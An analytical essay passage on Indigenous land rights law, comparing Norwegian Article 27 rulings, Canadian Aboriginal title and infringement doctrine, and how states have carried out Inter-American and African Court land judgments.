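In June 2026, in one of two more Norwegian rulings that year, an appeal court held that the licence for Øyfjellet, now Norway's largest wind farm, was invalid because the authorities had not properly studied the wind farm's effects. The herders' lawyer said the court agreed that the wind farm had in practice closed an important migration route, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Hålogaland lagmannsrett*. The company's lawyer said the court had found no human rights violation and no substantial harm to herding, and that the turbines would keep running.

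If that account is right, the herders did not meet the Article 27 threshold but still won on ordinary administrative law. Administrative law is therefore a useful fallback, though the state may be able to repair the licence with a better study. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Øyfjellet Wind anker ugyldig konsesjon til Høyesterett* reported that the company has appealed to the Supreme Court.

In October 2026 the Sámi Parliament lost its appeal against the decision to supply the Melkøya gas plant with electricity from the grid, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Sametingets Melkøya–anke nådde ikke fram i lagmannsretten* (2026). The court ruled entirely for the state.

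### When the harm is only partial

States often win when judges consider the harm partial. Finland won all three Länsman cases. In 2017 Norway's Supreme Court allowed a road through reindeer pasture on the island of Reinøya and concluded from the Committee's decisions that "it takes a lot" to violate Article 27. Nobody has defined the threshold precisely, so officials can reasonably expect many projects to pass.

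Under a threshold test, the quality of the state's reasons also doesn't matter. If the harm is limited, the state may allow a quarry for decorative stone just as it may build a road to a hospital, although a court that weighed the interests might stop the quarry. Weighing has protected herders in Norway. In 2013 the energy authorities refused a wind farm at Kvalsund after weighing its social benefits against its effects on reindeer herding and biodiversity, according to the Norwegian Human Rights Institution's *Human Rights Protection against Interference*.

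The main advantage of a threshold is that a minority's protection does not weaken merely because more people would benefit from a project. When judges weigh interests, a large enough number of beneficiaries can outweigh almost any loss to a small group. Under Article 27, judges look only at what the minority loses. If the Fosen turbines had powered ten times as many homes, the herders' loss would have been the same and so would the ruling, unless the extra demand had created a real conflict with another basic right.

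A minority's small size can even strengthen its claim under this rule. On Fosen, the loss of one of the three families in a herding group would have endangered the other two, whereas a larger herding community might have absorbed the loss. A judge who added up gains and losses would give a smaller group less weight, even though it is often closer to collapse.

The two methods can also be combined. The Inter-American Court weighs interests under its four-part test but does not let a state deny a people's survival. A similar rule for Article 27 would protect minorities against both pointless projects with limited effects and useful projects that would end their way of life.

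A large majority can still weaken the threshold indirectly. Judges who are not allowed to weigh a project's popularity openly can call its impact limited instead, and outsiders would find that hard to detect. A growing majority also wants more power lines, roads and mines, each of which may fall below the threshold on its own. The threshold can prevent the combined harm only if judges count the earlier losses. In the Länsman cases, the Committee accepted that principle but never found that the total was too high.

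## When Canadian law allows Aboriginal title to be infringed

Canadian judges openly weigh an Indigenous people's loss against public benefits, which the judges in the Fosen case refused to do. Section 35(1) of Canada's constitution recognises and affirms the "existing aboriginal and treaty rights" of Aboriginal peoples. Like Article 27, it has no clause on limits. The Norwegian judges concluded that this barred them from weighing, but Canada's Supreme Court concluded that it left the limits for judges to set, and since 1990 it has been working out when a government may infringe these rights.

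The most important of these rights is Aboriginal title, a collective right to land that a people occupied exclusively before the Crown (the British and later the Canadian state) claimed sovereignty. Until section 35 took effect in 1982, the federal parliament could extinguish Aboriginal rights if it made its intention clear. Governments can no longer extinguish these rights, and can infringe them only if they can justify it.

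### Salmon, herring eggs and the first test

In 1984 Ronald Sparrow, a member of the Musqueam band, fished on the lower Fraser River with a net 45 fathoms long, although the band's licence allowed only 25. He admitted this and argued that the limit infringed his Aboriginal right to fish. In *R. v. Sparrow* (1990), the Supreme Court accepted that he had such a right and set out how the government could justify limiting it.

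To justify an infringement, the government needs a "compelling and substantial" objective, such as conserving the fish. The Court rejected "the public interest" as too vague. The government must also act honourably, much as a trustee acts for a beneficiary. In a fishery, that means putting Aboriginal food fishing ahead of everything except conservation. If conservation allows a catch of only 10,000 salmon and the Musqueam need 10,000 for food, commercial and sport fishers get none.

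The Court loosened this rule in *R. v. Gladstone* (1996), a case about two Heiltsuk brothers who tried to sell herring eggs without the right licence. It accepted that the Heiltsuk had a right to sell the eggs commercially. But people need only so much fish for food, while a right to sell is limited only by demand, so strict priority could have given the Heiltsuk the whole commercial fishery. The Court later explained in *Delgamuukw v. British Columbia* (1997) that a government in this situation has to show only that it took the right into account and allocated the fish in a way that respects the right's priority.

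*Gladstone* also let governments pursue new objectives, including "economic and regional fairness" and recognition that other groups have long relied on the fishery. The second objective is uncomfortable because it makes newcomers' past use a reason to limit the rights of the people who were there first.

To decide whether a government has respected the priority, judges can compare a people's share of the fishery with its share of the population. By that measure, a people with one per cent of the population and five per cent of the licences would look generously treated, even if it depended on fish far more than its neighbours did. Judges also consider how important the fishery is to the people's well-being, so the comparison does not settle the matter. But it still allows a group's small size to count against it, which the rule in *Sparrow* had prevented.

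### What title gives its holders

In *Delgamuukw*, hereditary chiefs of the Gitksan and Wet'suwet'en claimed 58,000 square kilometres of northern British Columbia. After 318 days of testimony, the trial judge dismissed the claim, partly because he gave no independent weight to the peoples' oral histories, which they repeat and check at feasts. The Supreme Court held that courts must put such histories on an equal footing with written documents, since most Aboriginal societies kept no written records. It ordered a new trial, which never took place, and defined Aboriginal title for the first time.

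British Columbia argued that title was at most a right to carry on traditional activities on the land without outsiders. The chiefs argued that it was as good as ordinary ownership, except that they could not sell. The Court chose a position between these two:

- The people has the exclusive right to use the land and to decide how to use it, and the uses need not be traditional.
- Title includes the minerals. In the Saramaka case, by contrast, the people had no established claim to the gold under their land.
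- The community holds the land together and can transfer it only to the Crown.

To prove title, a people must show that it occupied the land exclusively when the Crown claimed sovereignty, which in British Columbia was 1846. Regular hunting or fishing over a definite area can be enough. If the people relies on its present occupation as evidence, it must show some continuity with the earlier period, but the occupation need not be unbroken, because colonists may have interrupted it. A people that arrived after the Crown, as the N'djuka founders of Moiwana did, could not meet this test.

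The Court then turned to infringement. In paragraph 165 of the judgment, Chief Justice Antonio Lamer listed objectives that can "in principle" justify it:

- farming, forestry, mines and hydroelectric dams;
- "general economic development" in the province's interior;
- conservation of nature and of threatened species;
- new infrastructure, and "the settlement of foreign populations" to support these aims.

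To justify an infringement, the government needs more than an objective on the list. It must always consult the Aboriginal nation that holds title, and in most cases its duty is "significantly deeper than mere consultation". Some cases may even require the nation's full consent. The government will ordinarily owe fair compensation too.

### The limit that protects later generations

Aboriginal title also restricts its own holders. In *Delgamuukw* the Supreme Court of Canada held that a people may not use its land in ways irreconcilable with the attachment on which its title rests. For example, a people that proved title through hunting could not strip-mine the hunting ground, and one that proved it through ceremonies could not turn the site into a car park. To use the land in such ways, a people must first surrender it to the Crown, usually for payment.

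Lamer compared this to an old English rule for life tenants, who may use a property until they die, when it passes to the next owner. They can live in the house and farm the fields, but they cannot wreck the property for that owner. Future members of the Aboriginal people are in the next owner's position.

The comparison explains why a limit might be fair, but not why judges should decide which uses fit the people's attachment to the land. An ordinary landowner can build a car park on a hunting ground without asking anyone. Lamer denied that he was putting Aboriginal peoples in a "legal straitjacket", and his rule can allow farms, houses and oil wells. But it is stricter than anything the Inter-American Court has imposed on Awas Tingni, which was free to sign a logging contract.

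Under *Delgamuukw*, a people could not strip-mine its own hunting ground, yet mining was among the reasons a government could infringe its title.

In *Tsilhqot'in Nation v. British Columbia* (2014), the Supreme Court restated the limit and largely closed this gap. The group holding title can make some permanent changes to the land, but may not use it in a way that would substantially deprive future generations of its benefit. This rule is better than the one in *Delgamuukw* because a community can give up hunting for tourism without endangering its title, as long as the land remains useful to its grandchildren. The Court applied the same limit to governments, so they cannot justify an infringement that would substantially deprive future generations of the land's benefit.

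### Consulting a people that has not yet proved title

Most claims to Aboriginal title in British Columbia remain unproven, because the province signed few treaties and trials take decades. A people could win its case and find that loggers had already cleared the forest. In *Haida Nation v. British Columbia* (2004), the Supreme Court tried to prevent this.

The Haida had claimed the islands of Haida Gwaii for more than a century. In 1999 the province let the timber company Weyerhaeuser take over a licence to log there, without the Haida's consent. The Court held that the Crown must consult an Indigenous people whenever it knows that they may have an Aboriginal right or title and is considering something that might harm that right or title. Otherwise, they might win their claim only to find their land "changed and denuded".

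How much the Crown has to do depends on how strong the claim is and how serious the harm could be. If the claim is weak and the harm small, officials may only have to give notice, share information and discuss any concerns. If the claim is strong and the harm could be irreversible, the Indigenous group should be able to make submissions, take a formal part in the decision and receive written reasons. The Crown may also have to change its plans, which Canadian lawyers call accommodation. The Haida had a strong claim, and the old-growth cedar at stake was central to their culture, so the province owed them much more than notice.

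The Court held that the duty to consult does not give a people a veto while its claim is unproven. It also held that companies themselves have no duty to consult, though the Crown may delegate some of the practical work to them. The Inter-American Court was stricter in Sarayaku, holding that Ecuador could not delegate consultation to the oil company.

The weakness of the *Haida* rule is that the government judges the strength of claims against itself. A court can review that assessment, but only if the claimants find the money to sue. The rule is still an improvement, because provinces could often treat claimed land as empty until a judge ruled otherwise before it was introduced.

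### The first declaration of title

In 1983 British Columbia licensed a company to log land that the Tsilhqot'in regarded as theirs. In 2014 the Supreme Court unanimously declared that the Tsilhqot'in held Aboriginal title to about 1,750 square kilometres, the first time it had made such a declaration.

The main dispute was how intensively a people must have used land to own it. The province's Court of Appeal required intensive use of definite tracts and found title only to small areas, according to the Asper Centre's *Tsilhqot'in Nation v British Columbia*. The Supreme Court rejected that approach, which would have left the Tsilhqot'in with their village sites and fishing rocks but not the land between them. They numbered only about 400 when the Crown claimed sovereignty, which works out to more than 400 hectares a person. Nicaragua had called a claim to less land per person irrational.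 The Canadian judges held that the land was harsh and could have supported no more than about 1,000 people, so a small population did not show weak occupation.

Because title includes control of the land, governments and companies must ask the holders for consent before using it. If the holders refuse, the government can proceed only by justifying the infringement, as the law firm Osler explains. It must show that it consulted and accommodated the holders, that it had a compelling and substantial objective, and that its action is consistent with its fiduciary duty, the trustee-like duty from *Sparrow*. The Court has since read that duty as including proportionality, much like the Inter-American Court's test.

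The province argued that the logging would bring economic benefits and help stop a mountain pine beetle infestation. The trial judge found that it was not economically viable and would not have stopped the beetle, and the Supreme Court agreed that the province had no compelling objective. A government therefore cannot rely on "forestry" as a category and has to prove the benefit of the particular project.

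### How a mine would be tested

Suppose that a First Nation, the usual Canadian term for such a people, has proven title to 1,000 square kilometres. A company wants to dig an open-pit copper mine there. The pit and its waste would cover 20 square kilometres, beside a lake where salmon spawn. The company expects to employ 500 people and pay $100 million a year in tax. The First Nation refuses, and the province wants to approve the mine anyway. A court would examine the decision roughly as follows:

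1. Consultation: Did the province consult deeply, at an early stage, and change the plan in response? If it approved the company's original design after a few meetings, it loses here.
2. Objective: Mining is on the *Delgamuukw* list, but the province must show that this mine would really bring the jobs and revenue it promises. Judges consider the objective from the First Nation's perspective as well as the public's.
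3. Future generations: Would the mine substantially deprive the First Nation's descendants of the land's benefit? The pit covers only two per cent of the territory. But if the waste poisoned the only salmon lake, the loss would be much larger than the area suggests.
4. Necessity: Would infringing title achieve the objective, and does the plan go no further than it must? If the company could store the waste in a dry valley for another $200 million, the province would struggle to defend the lakeside site.
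5. Balance: Do the expected benefits outweigh the harm to the First Nation?
6. Compensation: The province would ordinarily have to pay for the infringement, and perhaps secure the First Nation a share in the mine.

A lakeside mine would probably fail at the third or fourth step. A redesigned mine that stored its waste safely and gave the First Nation a large share of the profits might pass, even without the First Nation's consent. Nobody can be sure, because no government has yet persuaded the Supreme Court that it was justified in infringing proven title.

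A large population has the advantage in the final weighing, because more jobs and more tax count in the mine's favour. But at the third step, no amount of revenue can justify a mine that would ruin the land for the First Nation's descendants. The Saramaka judgment sets a similar limit by protecting a group's survival as a people.

If the First Nation had claimed title but not proven it, the province would have to consult it under *Haida* and could then approve the mine over its objections. Most proposed mines in British Columbia are on land where title is unproven. Governments therefore have a reason to keep title cases in court for as long as possible. The Supreme Court partly remedied this in *Tsilhqot'in*, which held that if a government starts a project without consent and a First Nation later proves title, the government may have to cancel the project. An investor about to spend a billion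 dollars on a pit has good reason to make a deal early.

### Does paragraph 165 bring the old argument back?

Critics of paragraph 165 argue that the Court again allowed productive use to justify limiting Indigenous land rights, which the constitution was supposed to restrain. In 1990 the Court found "the public interest" too vague to justify limiting a right to fish, but in 1997 it accepted "general economic development", which is hardly more precise, as a reason to limit a right to land. The critics consider "the settlement of foreign populations" worse, since colonial governments had taken the land for settlement in the first place.

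Beverley McLachlin, then a judge of the Court, had made a similar objection to the wider objectives of *Gladstone*. In a 1996 dissent in a related fishing case, she argued that the Crown could not transfer part of an Aboriginal right to others without a treaty or the holders' consent. But she joined Lamer's opinion in *Delgamuukw*, and as chief justice she wrote the *Tsilhqot'in* judgment, which quoted his list with approval.

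In *Sovereignty's Alchemy*, John Borrows (1999) argues that *Delgamuukw* improved the protection of title somewhat but kept a legal framework that undermines it, because the judges accepted Crown sovereignty without examining it. This objection is unlikely to succeed in a Canadian court, which can hardly rule that Canada has no authority over the land. But it does show that the power to infringe title depends on assuming Crown sovereignty over the Gitksan, who never agreed to join the political community whose needs are supposed to justify limiting their rights.

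Lamer defended infringement by arguing that Aboriginal societies are part of "a broader social, political and economic community", and that reconciling them with that community requires some limits on their rights. Title claims also cover much of British Columbia, so without any override a single people could stop a power line or a flood barrier that millions need. Lamer's defenders can add that paragraph 165 covers only one step of the test for justifying infringement, and that British Columbia lost in *Tsilhqot'in* although forestry is on the paragraph's list.

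This is a good defence of some power to override title, but not for every purpose on the list. One owner can hold up a power line, whereas a company with a profitable mine can usually afford terms that the owners will accept. An override for mining mostly lets the company and the province pay the owners less. James Anaya's objection to overriding rights merely to raise revenue would rule out such an override, but Canadian law does not.

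The list also weakens a people's position in negotiations that never reach a judge. The risk of cancellation under *Tsilhqot'in* strengthens that position, and so far it seems to have the greater effect where a people has proved its title.

### Title under somebody else's warehouse

The Tsilhqot'in had left privately owned land out of their claim by the time it reached the Supreme Court of Canada. The Cowichan, from Vancouver Island, included privately owned land in theirs. They claimed the site of a summer fishing village on the Fraser River, now part of Richmond, a city in the Vancouver area. After a 513-day trial, Justice Barbara Young of the British Columbia Supreme Court, the province's trial court, ruled in *Cowichan Tribes v. Canada* (2025) that they had Aboriginal title to part of the area they claimed.

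That part included federal, city and private land. Young held that the Crown's grants of private titles there had "unjustifiably" infringed Cowichan title (Powless, 2026, *B.C. landowner loses bid to reopen landmark Cowichan Aboriginal title case*). Settlement was on Lamer's list, so the ruling is further evidence that being on the list is not enough to justify infringement.

Her conclusion depended on another part of *Delgamuukw*, where the Supreme Court held that British Columbia had no power to extinguish Aboriginal title after it joined Canada in 1871. If the province could not extinguish title by passing a law, it could not do so by selling the land. The Cowichan therefore still held title on land that was now privately owned.

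The Cowichan did not ask the court to cancel private owners' titles. Young declared most of the titles held by the federal government and the city invalid, but suspended that declaration for eighteen months. She also told the province to negotiate with the Cowichan over the private land. Canada, British Columbia and Richmond appealed, as did the Musqueam and Tsawwassen First Nations, which have their own interests along the river.

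The largest private owner, Montrose Properties, has about 120 hectares of industrial land in the area, including distribution centres for Canadian Tire and Coca-Cola. It tried to reopen the trial, arguing that it should have been included. Young refused in June 2026 and called the attempt an "abuse of process" (Gupta, 2026, *First Nation chief says landowner waited too long*).

The owners' complaint deserves more sympathy than that ruling suggests. Even if Montrose could have joined the case earlier, a judge has declared that another title exists on its land without saying what that title allows the Cowichan to do there, and a bank needs to know that when deciding whether to lend against a warehouse.

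The Inter-American Court's approach in the Sawhoyamaxa case is clearer, because innocent buyers are the lawful owners and the community's claim is against the state. A Canadian settlement could reach a similar result if the province bought land from willing owners and compensated the Cowichan for the remaining land. The Haida and the province had already avoided this problem in 2024, when British Columbia recognised Haida title over all of Haida Gwaii and the Haida agreed to leave existing private titles in place.

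### The UN Declaration in Canadian courts

Consent plays a larger part in the UN Declaration than in *Haida*, so First Nations have asked courts to use the Declaration to strengthen the duty to consult. The 2021 federal act on the Declaration was at issue in *Kebaowek First Nation v. Canadian Nuclear Laboratories* (2025). Canada's nuclear regulator had approved a disposal site for radioactive waste at Chalk River, Ontario, about a kilometre from the Ottawa River. The regulator had declined to decide how the Declaration affected its duty to consult.

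Justice Julie Blackhawk of the Federal Court held that the regulator should have interpreted the duty to consult in light of the Declaration, including Article 29 on hazardous materials. This required a more demanding process, aimed at agreement and adapted to Kebaowek's laws and customs. She also held that free, prior and informed consent is not a veto, so Kebaowek did not have the final say over the site. Canadian Nuclear Laboratories appealed.

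British Columbia had passed its own act, the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples Act (DRIPA), in 2019. The Gitxaała Nation and the Ehattesaht First Nation relied on it to challenge the province's online system for registering mineral claims, which let prospectors acquire claims on their territories before anyone had consulted the two nations.

In 2023 a trial judge held that the province had a constitutional duty to consult them, but that the act had not made the Declaration part of provincial law. The Court of Appeal disagreed with him about the act in December 2025, by two votes to one. It held that the province has a legal duty to bring its laws into line with the Declaration, in consultation with Indigenous peoples, and that judges can enforce it. The Supreme Court of Canada agreed in May 2026 to hear the province's appeal. The court's case file lists several provinces, mining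 groups and dozens of First Nations, including Kebaowek, among the participants.

The ruling alarmed the province's government, then under the New Democratic Party, because it exposed every provincial law to a similar challenge. Premier David Eby's attempts to change the act provoked an outcry, which Waters described in *B.C.’s DRIPA drama, explained* (2026). A Conservative government took office in November 2026 and plans to repeal the act.

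On 2 December the new attorney general, Caroline Elliott, asked the Supreme Court to postpone the appeal until after the spring 2027 session, because repeal would leave almost nothing to decide. She said the act had created "significant economic uncertainty" (Fraser Valley News Network, *BC Attorney General Asks Supreme Court of Canada to Hold Off*, 2026). Grand Chief Stewart Phillip of the Union of British Columbia Indian Chiefs predicted that repeal would bring more uncertainty (Joveski, *UBCIC Grand Chief warns of legal battles*, 2026).

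Elliott is right that repealing the act would not change the province's constitutional duties, because *Haida* and *Tsilhqot'in* would still apply. But the act also allows the government to agree that a project needs a First Nation's consent, even where nobody has proved title. According to Follett Hosgood's *Amidst DRIPA Criticism, BC Claims a Win for Collaborative Decision-Making* (2026), the approval of the Eskay Creek mine in January 2026 was the first such decision. In July the province made a similar agreement with the Simpcw First Nation over the Yellowhead copper project (Bennett Jones, *BC Signs DRIPA Agreement Requiring Simpcw Consent for Yellowhead Copper Project*, 2026).

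These agreements avoid the problems of paragraph 165, because a government that has promised to respect a refusal does not need to justify overriding it. They also let a company find out whether it has consent before it builds. Without them, a company would again have to estimate the strength of an unproven claim, and a court might recognise title after the mine had opened. The province's argument that repeal would create certainty is therefore weak for large projects, although it is stronger for the many provincial laws that *Gitxaała* opened to challenge.

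The federal government is also trying to speed up decisions with Bill C-39, introduced in September 2026, which would set a one-year limit for deciding on major projects once an application is complete. Brown (2026), a member of the Gitxaała Nation, argues in the commentary *Bill C-39, DRIPA, Gitxaała and the unfinished land question in BC* that governments cannot create certainty by hurrying decisions while removing a framework for settling the underlying disputes. A year may be enough to consult a people that has agreed to the process and has its own experts, but it is short for one that must first find out how a mine would affect its river. If British Columbia repealed its own act, the federal act of 2021 would remain in force, so First Nations could still use the Declaration to challenge a rushed federal approval, but they would have less to rely on against a provincial mining permit.

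## Whether states carry out the judgments

Canadian judges can cancel a permit that a ministry issued unlawfully, but international tribunals have no such power and depend on the losing government to survey the land, buy out the owners and issue the title. Only Nicaragua has completed land orders to the satisfaction of the court that issued them, and settlers have since overrun much of the region.

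| Community | Decision | Main order or request on land | What the state did | Delay or gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awas Tingni, Nicaragua | Judgment, 2001 | Title the territory within 15 months | Passed a titling law in 2003 and issued the title in 2008 | Settlers remain in the region's titled territories |
| Yakye Axa, Paraguay | Judgment, 2005 | Provide traditional or substitute land | Bought substitute land in 2012 | Still no public access road in 2018 |
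| Sawhoyamaxa, Paraguay | Judgment, 2006 | Provide traditional or substitute land within three years | Passed an expropriation law in 2014 | Failed to follow up the law |
| Saramaka, Suriname | Judgment, 2007 | Title the territory and review concessions | Carried out little of the judgment | No title and no law on collective land |
| Endorois, Kenya | Recommendations, 2009 | Return the land | Allowed limited access and shared some revenue | No full ownership as of 2023 |
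| Xákmok Kásek, Paraguay | Judgment, 2010 | Return 10,700 hectares | Returned at least part | More than a decade's delay |
| Ogiek, Kenya | Judgments, 2017 and 2022 | Issue a collective title within two years | Set up task forces | No title |

### Awas Tingni after the title

Nicaragua's Law 445 of 2003 created the titling procedure that the Inter-American Court had ordered. Its five stages run from a community's application, through the survey and the title, to the removal of people who have no right to be on the land.

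In December 2008, six years after the deadline, the government gave Awas Tingni title to about 73,000 hectares. That was less than half of what the state's mapping institute had measured, partly because neighbouring Miskito communities claimed some of the same forest. It was still more than eighty times what the old treaty formula would have given the community.

The Court closed the case in April 2009. But farmers, ranchers and loggers from the interior kept moving into the titled territories of the Atlantic region, and armed settlers have killed Mayangna and Miskito people there. The government has done very little to carry out the fifth stage. Removing settlers is harder than issuing a title, because many of them are poor and some bought their plots from people who had no right to sell them.

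The 2001 judgment dealt poorly with this problem. It required Nicaragua to keep others from damaging the territory only until the state had titled it. After that, the community had to rely on Nicaraguan police and courts, and the Court had stopped supervising the case.

### Paraguay: land without a road, and a law without a transfer

Paraguay bought substitute land for the Yakye Axa in 2012, but Correia reported in *Adjudication and Its Aftereffects in Three Inter-American Court Cases Brought against Paraguay* (2018) that the community could not reach it because no public road led there. When Correia explained this to a human rights lawyer, the lawyer replied that the judgment had at least been implemented. A court can make the same mistake if it records a purchase as compliance, so an order to provide land should require that the people can reach it and live on it.

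The Sawhoyamaxa stopped waiting in 2013 and reoccupied their land. In June 2014 the president signed a law expropriating it from the private owners, but according to ESCR-Net's *The Sawhoyamaxa case*, the government did not act on the law. The community has had possession since 2013 through its own action, and the state was slow to make that possession legally secure.

*The Elusive Promise of Indigenous Land Rights in Paraguay* (2025), written by people who have worked on land claims and litigation there, reports that the communities in all three Paraguayan cases waited more than a decade for the state to return at least part of their land. It also reports that Parliament has routinely rejected expropriation for two decades, partly on the ground that the land is productive, which the Court had refused to accept as a complete defence. The Court's rulings have therefore won land for particular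 communities without changing how Parliament treats other communities.

Nationally, Indigenous communities held or were acquiring about 1.14 million hectares by 2020, up from about 470,000 in the early 1990s. But in the Chaco, the state has returned less than half of the land it owes communities under the legal minimum of 100 hectares per family.

Some of the land came through settlements instead of judgments. The Inter-American Commission helped to negotiate three of them:

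- 21,844 hectares for the communities of Lamenxay and Kayleyphapopyet in 1999;
- 8,748 hectares for Kelyenmagategma in 2011;
- 219 hectares for Y'aká Marangatu in 2020.

A settlement has the advantage that the government has agreed to it, though governments probably settle the claims they find easiest to meet. Kelyenmagategma's claim was hardly easy, since ranch staff had burned houses there while police looked on.

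### Suriname: new concessions on untitled land

Suriname has not titled the Saramaka territory or passed a law that recognises collective ownership. In a 2011 monitoring order, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights considered reports that the government had granted new logging and mining concessions there since the judgment, leased land to a nature resort and improved a road through the territory.

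The Court held that until the Saramaka's territory was titled, any new concession without their consent and a prior impact assessment would directly violate the judgment. This rule is stricter than the one for titled land, where only large projects with a major impact need consent. It is a sensible way to discourage delay, because a government that does not know where a people's land ends should not grant rights over it.

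But the Court refused to revoke the new concessions or award compensation for damage from the road. It reasoned that the 2007 judgment had ordered neither remedy, and that in supervising a judgment it could only check whether the state had followed the existing orders. The Saramaka could therefore show that a concession violated the judgment and still not get it revoked.

A Surinamese court has since granted Indigenous and Maroon communities an injunction that stops the government from allocating about 535,000 hectares of other forest for farming without their consent. The injunction protects the forest only while it lasts, and the communities still need title. But it took effect before the forest was cleared, whereas the Saramaka won their judgment after loggers had already entered their land.

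### Kenya: what happened to the Ogiek orders

The African Court's 2022 judgment gave Kenya six months to publish the rulings, a year to set up the fund for the 157.85 million shillings in compensation, and two years to title the Ogiek's land. In October and November 2023, forest and wildlife guards evicted more than 700 Ogiek from Sasimwani and Nkareta. They burned houses and schools and seized livestock, according to Claridge's *From declaratory justice to enforceable authority* (2026). Claridge was the Ogiek's lead counsel, but Mongabay's *Violent evictions are latest ordeal for Kenya's Ogiek seeking land rights* (2023) also described burnt-out houses at Sasimwani.

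In May 2024 Kenya's Environment and Land Court in Nakuru dismissed the Ogiek's claim for protection because the Mau was legally a public forest and the government had never removed that status. That year, the National Land Commission recommended settling landless Ogiek on suitable land and considering permits to keep bees, gather medicines and worship in the forest. The African Court had already rejected this kind of access as a substitute for ownership.

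The ten Ogiek communities had meanwhile done much of the preparatory work themselves by agreeing on their boundaries, starting to map them, compiling registers of members and drawing up bylaws to protect the forest. In April 2025 the government began marking boundaries in the Mau, but it did so to carry out the Nakuru ruling against the Ogiek.

On 4 December 2025 the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights ruled on Kenya's compliance with its Ogiek judgments, its first compliance ruling in any case. It found partial compliance with the 2017 judgment, because Kenya had adopted some legislation and set up consultation forums. It also found that Kenya had paid nothing, titled no land and opened no talks with the companies that hold leases on Ogiek land. ESCR-Net's *Ogiek case* reports that Kenya had failed to implement any part of either judgment. That is slightly too harsh about the 2017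 judgment, but it fairly describes what the Ogiek had received.

Kenya blamed its delay in the Ogiek case on a lack of money and political reshuffles, according to The Standard's *Government cites financial constraints, political reshuffles in Ogiek case delay*. Neither excuse explains why it had not published the judgments, since publishing them costs almost nothing. The shortage of money is also hard to believe because, as Claridge notes, the government reportedly set aside 890 million shillings in 2025 to renovate the president's official residence, more than five times what it owed the Ogiek.

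In August 2026, President William Ruto announced payments of 200,000 shillings each to 13,000 other people evicted from the Mau (allAfrica, *Ruto Declares Mau Evictions Chapter Closed As 13,000 Evictees Receive Sh200,000 Each*, 2026). The total, 2.6 billion shillings, is about sixteen times the Ogiek's court award, which the government had not yet paid. A Kenyan court had rejected the other evictees' compensation claims in 2022 (Sayagie, *Ruto's Sh2.6b Mau payout raises legal questions*, 2026).

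In June 2026, Ogiek leaders said there had been no meaningful change in their land rights (Mbenywe, *Nine years after historic court win, Ogiek are still fighting*, 2026). In September, the *Joint Submission to the Committee on the Elimination of Discrimination against Women* (2026), by the Ogiek Peoples' Development Program, Land is Life and MADRE, still listed forced evictions and restricted access among the community's problems. By late November, the Treasury had asked for public comment on draft rules for managing the award (Sayagie, *Treasury opens public participation on Sh157.85m Ogiek compensation fund*). This is progress, but it came more than three years after the deadline for setting up the fund.

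### Two better results in Kenyan courts

The Endorois have received limited access to Lake Bogoria and a share of revenue, but did not have full ownership as of 2023, according to the encyclopedia article *Endorois case*. They had more success in February 2026 in a separate domestic case about Arabal, another part of their land, where the government had declared about 13,000 hectares a public forest in 2016.

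In *Over 18,000 survive eviction as court declares forest gazettement illegal*, Chepkwony (2026) reported that the judge, Millicent Odeny, cancelled the forest declaration, held that Arabal was community land and permanently barred the state from evicting the residents. More than 18,000 people had faced eviction. The forest service said that local elders had proposed the forest to protect a water catchment, but its minutes showed meetings with only a few selected leaders, and even they had objected.

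The Ogiek of Mount Elgon, a different group from the Ogiek of the Mau, also won a land case in Kenya. In 2022 a court in Bungoma struck down the notice that had turned their land at Chepkitale into a game reserve in 2000. According to *Ogiek's fight for community land rights* (Obare, 2026), the county government has not appealed. The community is registering more than 80,000 acres (about 32,000 hectares) and set up a land management committee in July 2026. It would then designate areas for grazing and settlement, according to *Ogiek begins formal registration of 80,000-acre land after court win* (Ndanyi, 2026).

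The Mount Elgon Ogiek are closer to a title after one domestic ruling than the Mau Ogiek are after two judgments from the African Court. The law explains much of the difference. At Arabal and Chepkitale, judges found that officials had converted community land without following the required procedure, so cancelling one notice was enough to restore its old status. In the Mau, the Nakuru court treated the forest's public status as valid and gave it priority over the African Court's finding that it was Ogiek land.

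Domestic courts are therefore a powerful remedy for a recent, badly documented taking. They are less useful against an old one that national law has accepted for decades, which is when a community most needs an international ruling.

### How supervision works

The Inter-American Court keeps a case open until the state has carried out every order. The process usually runs as follows:

1. The judgment sets deadlines and requires the state to report on its progress.
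2. The community's lawyers and the Inter-American Commission comment on the state's report.
3. The Court may call a hearing, often a private one, ask experts for information or visit the land.
4. It issues an order that lists what the state has done and what remains.
5. The state reports again, and the cycle continues.

The African Court has also begun to hold hearings on whether states carry out its judgments. It scheduled one in the Ogiek case for November 2024, but Kenya, whose report was already well over a year late, asked for more time. The Court gave it ninety days. Kenya filed the report in May 2025, nearly two years after the deadline, and the hearing took place in June.

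At the hearing, Kenya cited experience in the Americas to argue that complying with regional judgments can take eight to eleven years. That is close to what happened in Paraguay, but the delays there were themselves violations, and treating them as normal would let one government's delay become the standard for the next. The legal centres advising the Court told it that eight to eleven years was not a reasonable benchmark.

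When a state delays carrying out a judgment, the African Court can declare that it has broken its obligations, repeat the orders and demand a plan. It can also report the state to the African Union's assembly of heads of state, which may put diplomatic pressure on the government. In its December 2025 ruling, the Court chose not to report Kenya and gave it six months to submit a plan with timelines, responsible institutions, a method for titling and safeguards against evictions. Kenya's report was still outstanding in mid-2026, according to Claridge.

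The African Court also declined to order emergency measures against further evictions, reasoning that full compliance with its judgments would remove the harm. This is circular, because the Ogiek had asked for emergency measures precisely because Kenya was not complying. Claridge suggests that the Court wanted to avoid using emergency orders to indirectly enforce its judgments. But a short order forbidding evictions until the land was titled would have been easier to monitor than a general instruction not to undermine the judgments.

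Claridge considers the ruling a breakthrough because it makes compliance a legal question for judges as well as a political one. She concedes that the Court still cannot directly enforce its judgments. The ruling's main practical value may be that Kenya can no longer describe a task force as implementation without contradicting a court.

The Inter-American Court's political support is also weak. It can report a defiant state to the General Assembly of the Organization of American States, but the Assembly has no police and rarely acts on particular judgments. Nicaragua left the organisation in 2023.

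### How often states comply

*The Effectiveness of the Inter-American System of Human Rights Protection* (Fernando Basch and colleagues, 2010) examined 462 remedies from decisions and settlements of the Inter-American Commission and Court between 2001 and 2006. States had fully carried out 36 per cent, partly carried out 14 per cent and done nothing about the remaining half. They complied most readily when they had to pay money or make a public gesture, and very rarely when they had to investigate and punish the people responsible.

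These rates cover all kinds of human rights cases and count all remedies equally. A state that pays the costs and publishes the judgment but does not return the land has carried out two of three orders, which looks like a good record. Rates for land cases are therefore of little use unless they count the return of land separately from other remedies.

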